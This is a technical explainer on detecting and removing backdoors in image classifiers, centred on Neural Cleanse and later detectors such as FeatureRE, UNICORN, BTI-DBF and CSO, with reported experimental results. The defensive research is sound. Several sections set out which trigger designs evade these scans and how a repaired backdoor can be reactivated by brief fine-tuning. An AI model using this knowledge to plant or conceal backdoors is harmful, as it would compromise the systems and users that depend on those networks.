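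A defender who has models known to be clean or infected can use them to set the threshold. *CLIP-Inspector* recommends this where possible and otherwise uses a threshold of 2 on its own score. A threshold set this way can fail when the suspect model was trained differently from the reference models, as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) found with a detector for language models. The detector's threshold came from clean models trained with one recipe, and it wrongly flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the learning rate, which scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling the weight changes before comparing them removed both false alarms.

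### Networks with very few outputs

A network with $N$ classes yields only $N$ mask sizes for the test. An attacker who infects many classes leaves too few normal ones for comparison, and a network with few classes may have too few to begin with.

With two classes, the test cannot work at all, as Qiu and colleagues proved. Let the mask sizes be $t_1 < t_2$. The median is halfway between them, so both lie at the same distance $h = (t_2 - t_1)/2$ from it. The MAD is then also $h$, and each class has an index of

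$$\frac{h}{1.4826 \cdot h} \approx 0.67$$

Masks of 1 and 1,000 score the same as masks of 50 and 51. (If the two are equal, the index is zero divided by zero.)

With four classes, let the sizes be $a \le b \le c \le d$. The median $M$ is halfway between $b$ and $c$. Write $e$ for the distance from the median to either of these two, $L = M - a$ for the distance to the smallest mask and $R = d - M$ for the distance to the largest. The four distances are $e$, $e$, $L$ and $R$, and neither $L$ nor $R$ can be less than $e$. The MAD is therefore the average of $e$ and the smaller of $L$ and $R$, which gives the smallest mask an index of

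$$\frac{2L}{1.4826 \cdot (e + \min(L, R))}$$

If the smallest mask is no further from the median than the largest, then $\min(L,R) = L$. The fraction $L/(e+L)$ is at most 1, so the index is at most $2/1.4826$, or about 1.35. The test can therefore flag the smallest mask only if it lies further from the median than the largest does.

With only four classes, the smallest mask's anomaly index depends heavily on how spread out the other three masks are. For masks of 10, 70, 80 and 150, the smallest has an index of 1.25, and the test classifies the network as clean. Changing the 150 to 90 raises the index to 4.4, although the suspicious class is unchanged. False alarms are just as easy to produce: masks of 60, 78, 80 and 82 give the smallest an index of 6.4, because the other three happen to be close together. A scan of a Breakout agent's policy would have this problem, because the agent has four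 actions.

*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) detects backdoors without comparing classes with each other. In a two-class network, the method takes an image from one class and computes the smallest change that moves it into the other. It then applies this change to other images from the first class and records the share that also change class. The average of this share over many starting images is called the expected transferability. A change fitted to one image usually fails on others in a clean network, but in a backdoored network the change can be the trigger itself, which works on nearly all of them.

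Their threshold is ½, and the reason is short. For two random images, let $P_{\text{both}}$ be the probability that each image's change works on the other, and $P_{\text{none}}$ the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases only one of the two changes works, and it is equally likely to be either. The expected transferability is therefore

$$P_{\text{both}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - P_{\text{both}} - P_{\text{none}}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{\text{both}} - P_{\text{none}}\right)$$

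It exceeds ½ when changes transfer in both directions more often than in neither. This threshold doesn't depend on image size or the number of classes. The evidence that clean networks stay below it is mostly empirical, since Xiang and colleagues proved this only for a simplified linear classifier.

### What to inspect besides the index

Since the index can produce both false alarms and misses, a practitioner should look at the reconstructed trigger itself. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a trigger reconstructed for an uninfected class, "airplane", that worked almost perfectly and looked like an airplane. Some searches on face networks similarly produced the target person's features. A compact patch that resembles nothing in the target class is more suspicious. A shapeless result is weak evidence either way, because the triggers reconstructed from the two Trojan Attack networks also looked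 nothing like the originals.

The trigger should also work on images that the search did not use. When Wang and colleagues scanned with test images, they held out half of them for this check. If the success rate on the held-out images is low, the mask size means little. Even a high success rate doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, as the airplane example shows.

*CLIP-Inspector* combines the held-out success rate with how easily the search reached each class to compute its score. It classified 47 of 50 models correctly. On the same task, an adapted Neural Cleanse scored 0.495 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The success rate doesn't explain the whole difference, because *CLIP-Inspector* also searches for faint changes across the whole image, which suit the attacks it was tested on better than a small mask does.

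Finally, the practitioner should repeat the scan from several random starting points. *Pick your Poison* warns that the search can get stuck on a poor solution and miss even the patch triggers it was designed to find. Stopping early can also miss a trigger. In one model that Reese and colleagues describe, the target class's mask remained larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation. Each mask size is only an upper limit on the smallest that works, so it makes sense to keep the smallest working mask from several runs. Every class should get the same number of runs, because classes with more runs will tend to look more suspicious.

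Agreement between runs helps indicate how far to trust the result. The best evidence for this comes from a related method in *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026), which applies the same median-based score to small trial updates of a network's weights. It makes these updates once with clean images and once with images generated from the network itself. On 89 infected networks, the two versions named the same class in about 70% of cases, and that class was the true target 98.4% of the time. When they disagreed, the method kept about two candidate classes, which included the true target only 63% of the time.

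## Removing the backdoor with the reconstructed trigger

When the scan flags a class, the defender also has a reconstructed trigger that makes the network assign almost any input to that class. Wang and colleagues use this trigger to reject suspicious inputs, to switch off the neurons that respond to it, and to retrain the network to ignore it. Gao and colleagues contrast such repairs with blind removal, in which the defender tries to remove a backdoor without first checking whether the network has one. They consider repair after detection usually more efficient.

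All three remedies assume that the reconstructed trigger is a good enough substitute for the attacker's. An ordinary defender can't check this, but the researchers had the real triggers in the 2019 experiments, so they could measure whether the remedies worked against them.

### Filtering inputs

The filter leaves the network unchanged. The defender stamps the reconstructed trigger on clean images and finds the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer whose activity rises most. For each new input, the filter averages the activity of these neurons and rejects the input if the average is above a threshold. The defender can set the threshold using only clean images, for example at the value that 5% of them exceed.

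Wang and colleagues tested the filter on equal numbers of clean images and images with the real trigger. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it missed fewer than 1.63% of the triggered images in each of the four BadNets networks. It missed 4.3% in one Trojan Attack network and 28.5% in the other, and far more at lower false alarm rates.

The likely reason is that the reconstructed trigger and the attacker's trigger share few of their most strongly activated neurons in these two networks.

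A false alarm rate of 5% is also high for everyday use. If a car's camera reads 10,000 signs and one of them has the sticker, the filter will reject about 500 clean signs to catch that one. This could be tolerable for face recognition at a door, where a guard can check the people the system turns away, but not in a car that has to obey every sign. The filter makes most sense as a stopgap for a network that must stay in service while the defender prepares a repair, which is how Wang and colleagues present it.

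### Switching off neurons

Pruning a neuron means permanently setting its output to zero. The defender ranks the neurons by how much more active they are with the reconstructed trigger than without it, prunes them from the top of the list, and stops when the reconstructed trigger no longer works. In the traffic sign network, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer reduced the real trigger's success rate to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by 5.06 percentage points.

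The defender must switch off 30% of this layer's 512 neurons (about 150) to stop the attack, which is surprising because the top 1% (about five) are enough to cause it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning that weaker neurons can still produce the same output when the strongest are gone.

A few neurons can be enough to activate a backdoor even when removing it requires switching off many more. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and the target class wins when the trigger adds more than 40 points to its score. The five strongest neurons contribute 10 points each, and the other 95 contribute 1 point each. The top five are sufficient because they add 50 points, but the rest still add 95 without them. After switching off the top five, the defender has to switch off another 55 neurons to bring the total down to 40.

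The choice of layer matters too. In the YouTube Face network, pruning the second-to-last layer reduced the attack success rate to 1.6% but also cut accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. That layer has only 160 neurons for telling 1,283 people apart, so many neurons that respond to the trigger are also needed to recognise faces. Pruning the last convolutional layer, which comes earlier and still processes the image region by region, worked much better. In all four BadNets networks, it brought attack success below 1% and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 points, with at most 8% of the neurons pruned. A defender may have to try several layers.

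Pruning failed on Trojan Square. With 30% of the neurons switched off, the reconstructed trigger succeeded only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time. This is again because of the small overlap, as most of the pruned neurons were ones the attacker's trigger did not depend on. A defender without the attacker's trigger would have seen only the 10.1% and concluded that pruning had nearly worked.

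Pruning takes very little computation, and the ranking needs only unlabelled images. It is therefore the natural choice for someone who cannot retrain the network, provided there is some reason, such as a compact shape, to think the reconstructed trigger is close to the real one.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training on images that carry the reconstructed trigger but keep their correct labels, so a stop sign with the trigger on it is still labelled "stop". Wang and colleagues took 10% of the clean training images, added the trigger to a fifth of them and trained the network on this sample for one pass. The German traffic sign data has 35,288 training images, so the sample had about 3,529, of which about 706 carried the trigger.

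In symbols, unlearning looks for network weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{(x,y) \in C} \ell\big(y, f_\theta(x)\big) \; + \sum_{(x,y) \in S} \ell\big(y, f_\theta(A(x, m, \Delta))\big)$$

where $C$ is the set of images left clean, $S$ is the set to be stamped, and $y$ is the correct label of image $x$. The stamping function $A$ is the one from the trigger search, with the roles reversed. The search kept the weights fixed and varied the trigger to get the target class, whereas unlearning keeps the trigger fixed and varies the weights to get the correct class. The defender doesn't have to choose a layer, because training can adjust any weight that contributes to the error.

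The table gives the results for all six networks. Attack success always means success with the attacker's real trigger. The last two columns come from comparison runs, in which Wang and colleagues stamped the real trigger on the images or left all of them clean.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success before | After unlearning | After unlearning with the real trigger | After training on clean images only |
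|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.54% | 97.69% | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 96.51% | 92.91% | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.50% | 97.90% | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.0% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 95.69% | 97.38% | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 70.80% | 79.20% | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.0% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 71.40% | 78.80% | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

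Unlearning reduced the attack's success rate to at most 6.7%. The largest loss of accuracy was 3.6 points, in the traffic sign network. The same amount of training on clean images alone lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, so the trigger probably did not cause the loss. The accuracy gains of seven to eight points in the Trojan Attack networks also appeared when training used only clean images.

The sample came from the original training data, which the intended user often does not have. Wang and colleagues report that the amount of data made little difference, though for PubFig they used all 5,850 training images because there were so few. But *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) concludes that reliable removal still depends heavily on having adequate clean data.

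Neural Cleanse had mixed results in a test on newer backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied several removal methods, including Neural Cleanse, to networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. Each method could use 5% of the clean training images. Neural Cleanse cut the success rate of a BadNets patch from 99.7% to 1.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy. But two backdoors whose poisoned training images had kept their correct labels still succeeded 99.6% and 80.9% of the time. The average success rate after removal was 28.1% across eight kinds of backdoor.

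Unlearning takes more computation than pruning, but one to two orders of magnitude less than training from scratch. It is the best default for a defender who has labelled images and can retrain the model. Since one round may remove only one of several triggers, the defender should scan again afterwards. An agent's observations have no correct labels, so unlearning in agents needs a substitute for labels.

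### What clean images alone remove

The last column of the table comes from a control experiment that separates the effect of the trigger from that of extra training. In the four BadNets networks, a training pass over clean images left the attack success rate above 93%. Clean images never contain the trigger, so training on them does not penalise the network's response to it. The removal of these backdoors must therefore be due almost entirely to the stamped images.

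In the two Trojan Attack networks, retraining on clean images alone removed most or all of the backdoor. Adding the reconstructed trigger lowered attack success from 10.91% to 3.70% in Trojan Square and made no difference in Trojan Watermark, where attack success was already zero. This explains how unlearning could succeed with the same poorly matched trigger that had made pruning fail. The good results in the last two rows are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the reconstructed triggers.

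Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to how each attack stores its backdoor. The Trojan Attack relies on a few specific neurons, and a little clean training is enough to disturb them. BadNets adjusts all the layers, so more of the network carries the backdoor and clean training does not remove it.

Another possible explanation is that the Trojan Attack networks changed more. The attack had lowered their accuracy from 77.2% to about 71%, so further training on clean images had many errors to correct, while the BadNets networks already classified nearly everything correctly. But the traffic sign network changed enough to lose 4.5 points of accuracy and still kept its backdoor, which favours Wang and colleagues' explanation. The evidence from the Trojan Attack networks is limited, though, because both came from one attack on the same original face network.

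### Losses that average accuracy hides

Overall accuracy is a weak test of whether a repair has damaged a network. If all 43 traffic sign classes have the same number of test images, a 25-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.58 points, and small gains in other classes can cancel it. The 3.6-point drop after unlearning could in principle mean that the network had lost all its accuracy on one class and half on another.

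Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measured how often something like this happens. They applied six repair methods, including ordinary fine-tuning and pruning, to backdoored networks that classify traffic signs and everyday objects. For each method, they took the versions that had reduced attack success to 10% or less, picked the one with the best overall accuracy, and only then looked at individual classes.

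One repair of a traffic sign network raised overall accuracy by 0.69 points but lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class by 25 points. In a network with 100 classes, a pruning method lowered accuracy by 1.91 points overall and by 52 points on the target class. Checking the target class alone would not be enough, because in 36 of the 48 combinations of data, attack and repair, the target class never had the largest loss.

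Song and colleagues did not test Neural Cleanse, so it is unknown how much accuracy individual classes lose in its repair. Anyone with labelled images can easily check this by comparing each class's accuracy before and after the repair. In a car, a large loss of accuracy on stop signs could be as dangerous as the backdoor.

### Whether the backdoor stays removed

A low attack success rate after a repair shows that the trigger no longer works on the network in its present state, but the network may still retain some of what it learned about the trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested this by briefly retraining repaired networks on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. A network that had never had the backdoor did not learn it from so little training, so if a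 repaired network quickly regained it, that would suggest that the repair had left part of the original backdoor in place.

After five passes over these images, attack success had recovered by about 82 percentage points on average for a pruning method and 85 for a fine-tuning method. It rose much less in networks that had unlearned the real trigger, from an average of 1.3% to 2.2% in one set of four backdoors.

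To find out why, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network, $W_0$, with those of the repaired one, $W_1$:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

The mixture is the backdoored network at $t = 0$ and the repaired one at $t = 1$. With most repairs, the attack succeeded more than 20% of the time when the two networks contributed about equally. After unlearning with the real trigger, its success rate stayed at about 2% or less until the backdoored network supplied more than 80% of the mixture. The other repairs had stopped at the first weights where the attack failed, and a little retraining from there could restore the backdoor. Min and colleagues conclude that reconstructed triggers still miss part of what the network learned from the real one.

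Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) concluded in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* that backdoors lay dormant in repaired networks, including some repaired with Neural Cleanse. However, in one setting their altered triggers also succeeded 85% of the time on clean networks.

In their 2026 experiments, Zhu, Wei and colleagues repeated the retraining test with newer removal methods and ten kinds of backdoor. The table gives averages over all ten kinds.

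| Removal method | Attack success after removal | After brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with the real trigger | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| BTI-DBF, unlearning with reconstructed triggers | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| ANP, pruning | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| SAU, unlearning with adversarial examples | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| PAM, the remedy proposed by Min and colleagues | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU, the new method | 3.9% | 12.5% |

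PAM calculates its weight changes at a point slightly closer to the backdoored network, to push the repaired network further away from the backdoored one. In the 2024 tests on similar small photographs, PAM kept average attack success below 5% after retraining. The 45.2% in the newer test suggests that this result depended on which backdoors the researchers chose.

BI-BAU alters each training image so that it activates the backdoor but keeps its main content, then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. Two penalties also steer the weight changes away from what the network uses to classify clean images and towards what the backdoor uses. The result comes close to that of unlearning with the real trigger, but accuracy on clean images fell from 90.3% to 84.2%.

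The results behind these averages varied widely between backdoors. After unlearning with the real trigger and then retraining, attack success stayed below 3% for eight of the ten backdoors, but returned to 70.8% for one that used reflections in the image as its trigger. For the simple BadNets patch, the backdoor closest to those in the 2019 experiments, retraining raised attack success from 5.4% to 88.6% after BTI-DBF, but only from 0.6% to 3.6% after ANP.

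Zhu, Wei and colleagues compared the inner activity of networks repaired by Neural Cleanse with that of clean and backdoored networks, but did not report the retraining test for this method. Their underlying scale runs from 0 to 1, but they passed it through an S-shaped function, so a clean network scores 0.5 and the original backdoored one scores 0.73. After Neural Cleanse, the network with the patch backdoor scored 0.46, about the same as a clean network. A network whose trigger was a slight warping of the image scored 0.67, which is about 70% of the way from clean to backdoored on the underlying scale. Neural Cleanse may therefore remove a simple patch backdoor fairly thoroughly but leave much of another kind in place, though activity scores are a less direct test than retraining.

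Most of this evidence comes from small images. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on handwritten digits or the same ten-class photographs. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments, which showed that results on such data do not reliably carry over to harder tasks.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that, after pruning, as few as 50 poisoned examples were enough to bring back backdoors in a larger model that describes images. The comparison did not include a model that had never had the backdoor, so it is unclear how much of this was recovery and how much was new learning.

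The owner of a repaired network could bring the backdoor back by fine-tuning it on data that includes a few triggered images, even if the attacker can only send inputs to the network. Practitioners often fine-tune downloaded networks, so a repaired network needs trusted data for any later training and a new scan afterwards.

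## When the scan fails on image classifiers, and what later methods changed

A defender can repair only a backdoor that the scan has found, and the scan depends on several assumptions about the trigger and the network. In 2019 Wang and colleagues tested attacks that break some of these assumptions. Later researchers found more failures and changed the search to address them.

When Wang and colleagues gave every pixel of the square trigger a random colour, the scan still flagged all four BadNets networks, and unlearning lowered the attack's success rate to below 4.2%. Neural Cleanse also worked on triangle and checkerboard triggers in the traffic sign network.

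### Large triggers

To test how large a trigger the scan can detect, Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square in the traffic sign network from 4×4 pixels to 16×16, a quarter of the image. Beyond 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the target class's mask was about as large as the other classes' masks. The anomaly index then fell below 2, as it would for a clean network, so the defender gets no warning.

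The largest trigger the scan could detect covered 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes. With more classes, it takes a larger change to move every image into an uninfected class, so the scan can still detect a larger trigger. This fits the face network, which has 1,283 classes. But the limits for the digit network (10 classes) and the traffic sign network (43 classes) are nearly the same, so other differences between the tasks must matter too.

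In the infected traffic sign network that comes with the published code, the median mask size is 64. A square trigger larger than 8×8 pixels exceeds that, so its size no longer guarantees an unusually small mask. The scan probably kept working on squares up to 14×14 because the network reacted to only part of the square and the search could leave out the rest.

Wang and colleagues do not propose a fix for large triggers. They point out that people notice these triggers more easily, but this helps little when nobody looks at the images, as with a car's camera.

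### Many infected classes

In the traffic sign network, the outlier test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoor. The limits were 3 of 10 classes for digits, 24 of 65 for PubFig and 375 of 1,283 for YouTube Face.

A rough calculation shows why so few are enough. If the mask sizes of uninfected classes follow a normal distribution and every infected class lies three standard deviations below its mean, a single infected class among 43 has an index of about 2.9. Each further infected class lowers the median and adds another large distance from it, which raises the MAD. With eight infected classes the index is about 2.0, and with nine it is about 1.9, below the threshold.

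The search still reconstructed the correct trigger for every infected class, and all of these masks were smaller than those of the uninfected classes. A defender who sorts the masks by size and looks at them could still spot the infected classes, even though the index does not detect them.

The defender can also skip the test and unlearn the reconstructed triggers of all classes as a precaution. When Wang and colleagues infected all 43 classes, this unlearning lowered the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

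Infecting many classes also makes the attack less effective, at least in some networks. In YouTube Face, the average attack success rate dropped noticeably once more than 15.6% of the classes had a backdoor, well below the share at which detection failed.

### Several triggers for one class

The search returns one mask per class, so each scan finds at most one trigger for a given class. Wang and colleagues trained the traffic sign network to respond to any of nine white squares, each in a different position and all with the same target class. One round of scanning and repair removed only one of these triggers. After three rounds, each of the nine succeeded less than 5% of the time.

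Three rounds of repair removed nine triggers, so unlearning a square in one position must have helped remove squares in other positions. The squares all had the same shape and colour, so nine dissimilar triggers might take more rounds.

Repeated scanning is less promising against composite triggers, which consist of several parts. If no part works alone, the search has no small piece to find. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that Neural Cleanse and its extensions have significant difficulty with these triggers.

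### Triggers that work only on some classes

If the yellow sticker affects only stop signs, the search will miss it and return a larger mask, so "speed limit" will look like an ordinary class.

Wang and colleagues propose a separate search for each pair of source and target classes, using only images from the source class. This found a backdoor between two digits, but it multiplies the computation by roughly the number of classes. A model with 43 classes has 1,806 pairs. For YouTube Face, at 14.6 seconds per search, a full scan would take about 278 days. They suggest that a divide-and-conquer scheme could reduce the extra factor from the number of classes to its logarithm, but leave its evaluation to future work.

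False alarms also increase. If the mask sizes of clean pairs followed a normal distribution, about 41 of the 1,806 would fall below the threshold by chance. Some pairs are also naturally similar, since two speed limit signs may differ in a single digit.

K-Arm, a method from the US research programme TrojAI, shortens the scan by spending more time on promising candidates. It optimises one candidate at a time, favouring those whose masks are already small or shrinking quickly. The choice is partly random, so a candidate that starts badly can still be chosen later. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another well-known scanner, with slightly better accuracy.

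The computationally intensive scan is not always necessary, because a backdoor meant for one source class often affects images from other classes too. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) tested patch backdoors with one source class and one target class in networks that classify small photographs. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor and identified the right target class in 94% of trials. When training had suppressed the effect on other classes, the rate was only 48%.

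### Deeper networks and wrong settings

The failures so far come from an attacker's choices, but Qiu and colleagues also reported poor results for deeper networks with a small, fixed patch that the scan should have handled. In their eight comparisons, the index separated the infected network from its clean counterpart only once, for a 19-layer network that classified everyday objects.

The deeper the network, the more the reconstructed triggers resembled objects of the target class instead of the white patch. Qiu and colleagues suspect that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which makes it harder for the search to find the patch.

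Poor detection can also result from incorrect configuration. In a notice to users of the Neural Cleanse code, its developers say they have seen several such cases, and they offer to help anyone whose results fall far short of the published ones.

The misses that Qiu and colleagues reported are not enough to conclude that the method cannot find patches in deep networks. They used the original code but tested only one clean and one infected network in each comparison, and a badly tuned search could produce the same pattern of misses. They also judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three detectors they examined.

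Yang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Neural Cleanse found an ordinary patch backdoor in 90% of trials with 18-layer networks and in every trial with 34-layer networks trained on 40 classes of photographs. But it also flagged clean networks in 28% and 90% of trials, respectively. The search can therefore find a patch in networks this deep, but a positive result may be very weak evidence of a backdoor.

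The notice doesn't help much with a suspect network. A researcher who knows the trigger can tell when the settings are wrong, but a defender who sees a low anomaly index can't tell whether the settings are wrong or the network is clean. The best precaution is to try the settings first on a similar network with a known backdoor.

### Triggers that are not patches

Neural Cleanse assumes that a trigger puts the same colours in the same places on every image. Many newer triggers don't:

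- A warping trigger bends the whole image slightly, so the change to each pixel depends on what was there before.
- A filter trigger shifts the colours of the whole image, like a filter in a photo app.
- An input-dependent trigger uses a different pattern for every image.

*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) tested reconstructed triggers on images that the search had not used. Neural Cleanse's reconstructions succeeded 92% of the time when the backdoor used a patch, but only 64% to 74% for three colour filters, 62% for warping and 56% for a trigger that reduced colour precision. A low success rate on held-out images is therefore one sign that the search has assumed the wrong kind of trigger.

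Better ways of searching for a patch did not help with warping triggers. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), TABOR adds further penalties to the search to handle triggers of different shapes and in different places. In the UNICORN comparison, TABOR scored 95% on the patch, slightly better than Neural Cleanse, but on warping it scored only 65% and K-Arm 63%.

### FeatureRE: searching among the network's features

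A warping trigger changes different pixels in every image, but it may still change the network's features in the same way each time. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) based their FeatureRE method on this idea in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*.

A trigger works whatever else is in the picture, so the paper argues that the network should choose the target class whenever a few features take the values that the trigger gives them. With 512 features, for example, the trigger might fix 10 and leave 502 free. All the feature lists that share those 10 values form a flat slice of the feature space, which the paper calls a hyperplane. In networks with six kinds of backdoor, most images with the trigger lay close to such a slice, and clean images did not.

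FeatureRE looks for this slice and for a way of editing images that leads to it. It splits the network at the last convolutional layer into a part $g$, which turns an image into features, and a part $h$, which turns features into a class. It then solves

$$\min_{F,\,u} \; \ell\Big(y_t,\; h\big((1-u)\odot g(x) + u\odot v\big)\Big), \qquad v = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in X}\big(u\odot g(F(x))\big)$$

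where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. $F$ is a small network that edits images, and the mask $u$ selects features instead of pixels. The pattern $v$ holds the average values of the selected features over all edited images. The method puts these values into the features of a clean image and checks whether the network now chooses the candidate class $y_t$.

Without limits, $F$ could draw the target object. The search therefore penalises the difference between the edited and original images, the variation in the selected features across edited images, and the size of the feature mask whenever any of these exceeds a set limit. It alternates between improving $F$ and $u$.

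FeatureRE also drops the comparison between classes and instead reports a backdoor if the reconstructed feature change succeeds more than 80% of the time. In principle, this works when there are only two classes or when many are infected, cases the anomaly index cannot handle. But a fixed threshold could wrongly flag a clean network in which every class is easy to reach.

Across four datasets and seven kinds of attack, FeatureRE correctly classified 93% of networks as backdoored or clean on average. To remove a backdoor, it reverses the sign of the selected features, which lowered the attack success rate to 0.26% with almost no loss of accuracy. The method needs only ten clean images per class.

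### UNICORN: searching for a transformation

UNICORN keeps the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but applies them to a transformed version of the image:

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot\Delta\big)$$

The function $\phi$ converts the image into another representation, and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as the stamping formula from 2019. For a colour filter, a suitable $\phi$ would produce a representation in which the filter changes the same few numbers for every image, so that a small mask can describe it.

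Since the defender doesn't know the right representation, UNICORN searches for it too. It uses two small networks to approximate $\phi$ and its inverse, and adjusts them together with the mask and pattern. The search requires that converting an image to the representation and back nearly reproduces the original, that the mask covers at most 10% of the representation, and that the stamped image looks similar to the clean one.

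A further requirement, called disentanglement, is that the trigger must work independently of the picture. The method takes the features that seem to belong to the trigger from one stamped image and combines them with the remaining features of a different clean image, and the network should still choose the target class. In one network design, the reconstructed triggers succeeded 94% of the time on average with this requirement and 65% without it.

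UNICORN averaged 95.6% across all networks and eight kinds of trigger. For warping, it reached 99.95%, compared with 62% for Neural Cleanse. However, these figures come from infected networks, and a search that can choose almost any transformation may also find one that works on a clean network.

Yang and colleagues' tests suggest this is a real problem. UNICORN wrongly flagged clean networks in 48% of their trials on small photographs. They left it out of their tests on the larger 40-class dataset because it took too long to run.

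### BTI-DBF: separating the features first

BTI-DBF reverses the order of the work. It first tries to separate the features that the network uses for ordinary classification from those that belong to the backdoor, and only then looks for a trigger. For clean images $x$ with correct labels $y$, it finds a feature mask by solving

$$\min_{u} \; \ell\big(y,\, h(g(x)\odot u)\big) - \ell\big(y,\, h(g(x)\odot(1-u))\big)$$

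The selected features should be enough to classify the image correctly. The remaining features should be useless for this, which makes them the candidates for the backdoor. The method then searches for a change to the image that shifts the remaining features as much as possible while leaving the selected ones alone. It does not have to try every class in turn.

*BAN* (2024) identified a flaw in the separation. The formula doesn't limit the size of the mask, so the search can make both terms favourable by selecting every feature, which leaves none for the backdoor. *BAN* replaced this step with one that constrains the mask and reports that this overcame the problem.

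Reconstruction quality still depends on the kind of trigger. In an example from *REFINE* (2025), BTI-DBF recovered a patch well, but when the attacker had blended a faint pattern over the whole image, the reconstruction was quite different from that pattern. A defender who uses an inaccurate reconstruction to clean incoming images may damage their normal content and leave the trigger in place.

### Keeping the target class's own features out

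Several of these failures occur because a search can reach a class by drawing what the class normally looks like instead of activating the backdoor. Yang and colleagues make this less likely with class subspace orthogonalization (CSO). Judging by their own comparison, CSO is the strongest recent successor to these methods.

They explain it with a linear classifier, which gives each class $k$ a score $w_k^\top z$ for a feature vector $z$. In certain standard classifiers, the weights $w_k$ of a clean class are a combination of that class's training examples. The target class has an extra component from the examples with the trigger. Now look for the highest possible score, but only in directions at right angles to the class's own clean examples:

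$$l_k = \max_z \; w_k^\top z \qquad \text{subject to } \|z\| = 1 \text{ and } z \perp \text{all clean examples of class } k$$

The result is zero for every clean class, and positive for the target class if the trigger adds something the clean examples lack.

Suppose there are only two features, and clean images vary only in the first. A clean class with unusually distinctive features has weights $(5, 0)$, and the target class has weights $(3, 2)$. Without the restriction, the highest scores are 5 for the clean class and $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.6$ for the target class, so the clean class looks more suspicious. With the restriction, only the second feature counts, and the scores are 0 for the clean class and 2 for the target class.

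Deep networks don't separate so neatly, so CSO uses a penalty instead of a strict rule. From ten clean images per class, it learns a mask $u_t$ for the features that normally identify class $t$. It then penalises a stamped image $x'$ for resembling them:

$$C_t(x') = \frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x \in D_t} \max\Big(0,\; \cos\big(g(x'),\, u_t\odot g(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $D_t$ is the set of clean images of class $t$, and the cosine measures how closely two feature vectors point in the same direction. Adding this penalty to the Neural Cleanse objective gives a version called NC-CSO. The rest of the method, including the comparison of mask sizes, stays the same.

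Yang and colleagues also added the penalty to MMBD, a detector that does not reconstruct a trigger that can be stamped onto images. For each class, MMBD searches for any input that makes the network score that class above the others by the widest possible margin. The table gives the share of correct results on small photographs. For infected networks, a result counts as correct only if the method also named the right target class. Each figure covers five runs on each of ten networks.

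| Method | Clean networks | Patch | Blended pattern | Warping | Input-dependent | Reduced colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72% | 90% | 82% | 26% | 44% | 0% |
| NC-CSO | 70% | 100% | 100% | 54% | 74% | 18% |
| UNICORN | 52% | 54% | 76% | 56% | 34% | 40% |
| BTI-DBF | 0% | 72% | 100% | 34% | 32% | 6% |
| MMBD-CSO | 96% | 92% | 100% | 88% | 84% | 36% |

The original BTI-DBF flagged every clean network, even with the decision rule that Yang and colleagues added for the table. A stricter rule raised its accuracy on clean networks to 40% but lowered its detection of patches to 12%.

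These tests were deliberately hard because the attacker altered as few training images as would still produce an effective backdoor. For the patch, that was 0.1% of the training set, compared with 10% to 20% for the 2019 networks. UNICORN's detection rate for patches was 54% here, down from 95% when 5% of the training images carried the trigger. The drop shows that a detector's published success can depend on how heavily the attacker trained the backdoor, which a defender cannot know.

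The penalty improved Neural Cleanse on every trigger in the table but did not reduce its false alarms on these networks. It did reduce them on traffic signs, where the share of clean networks that passed rose from 62% to 74%.

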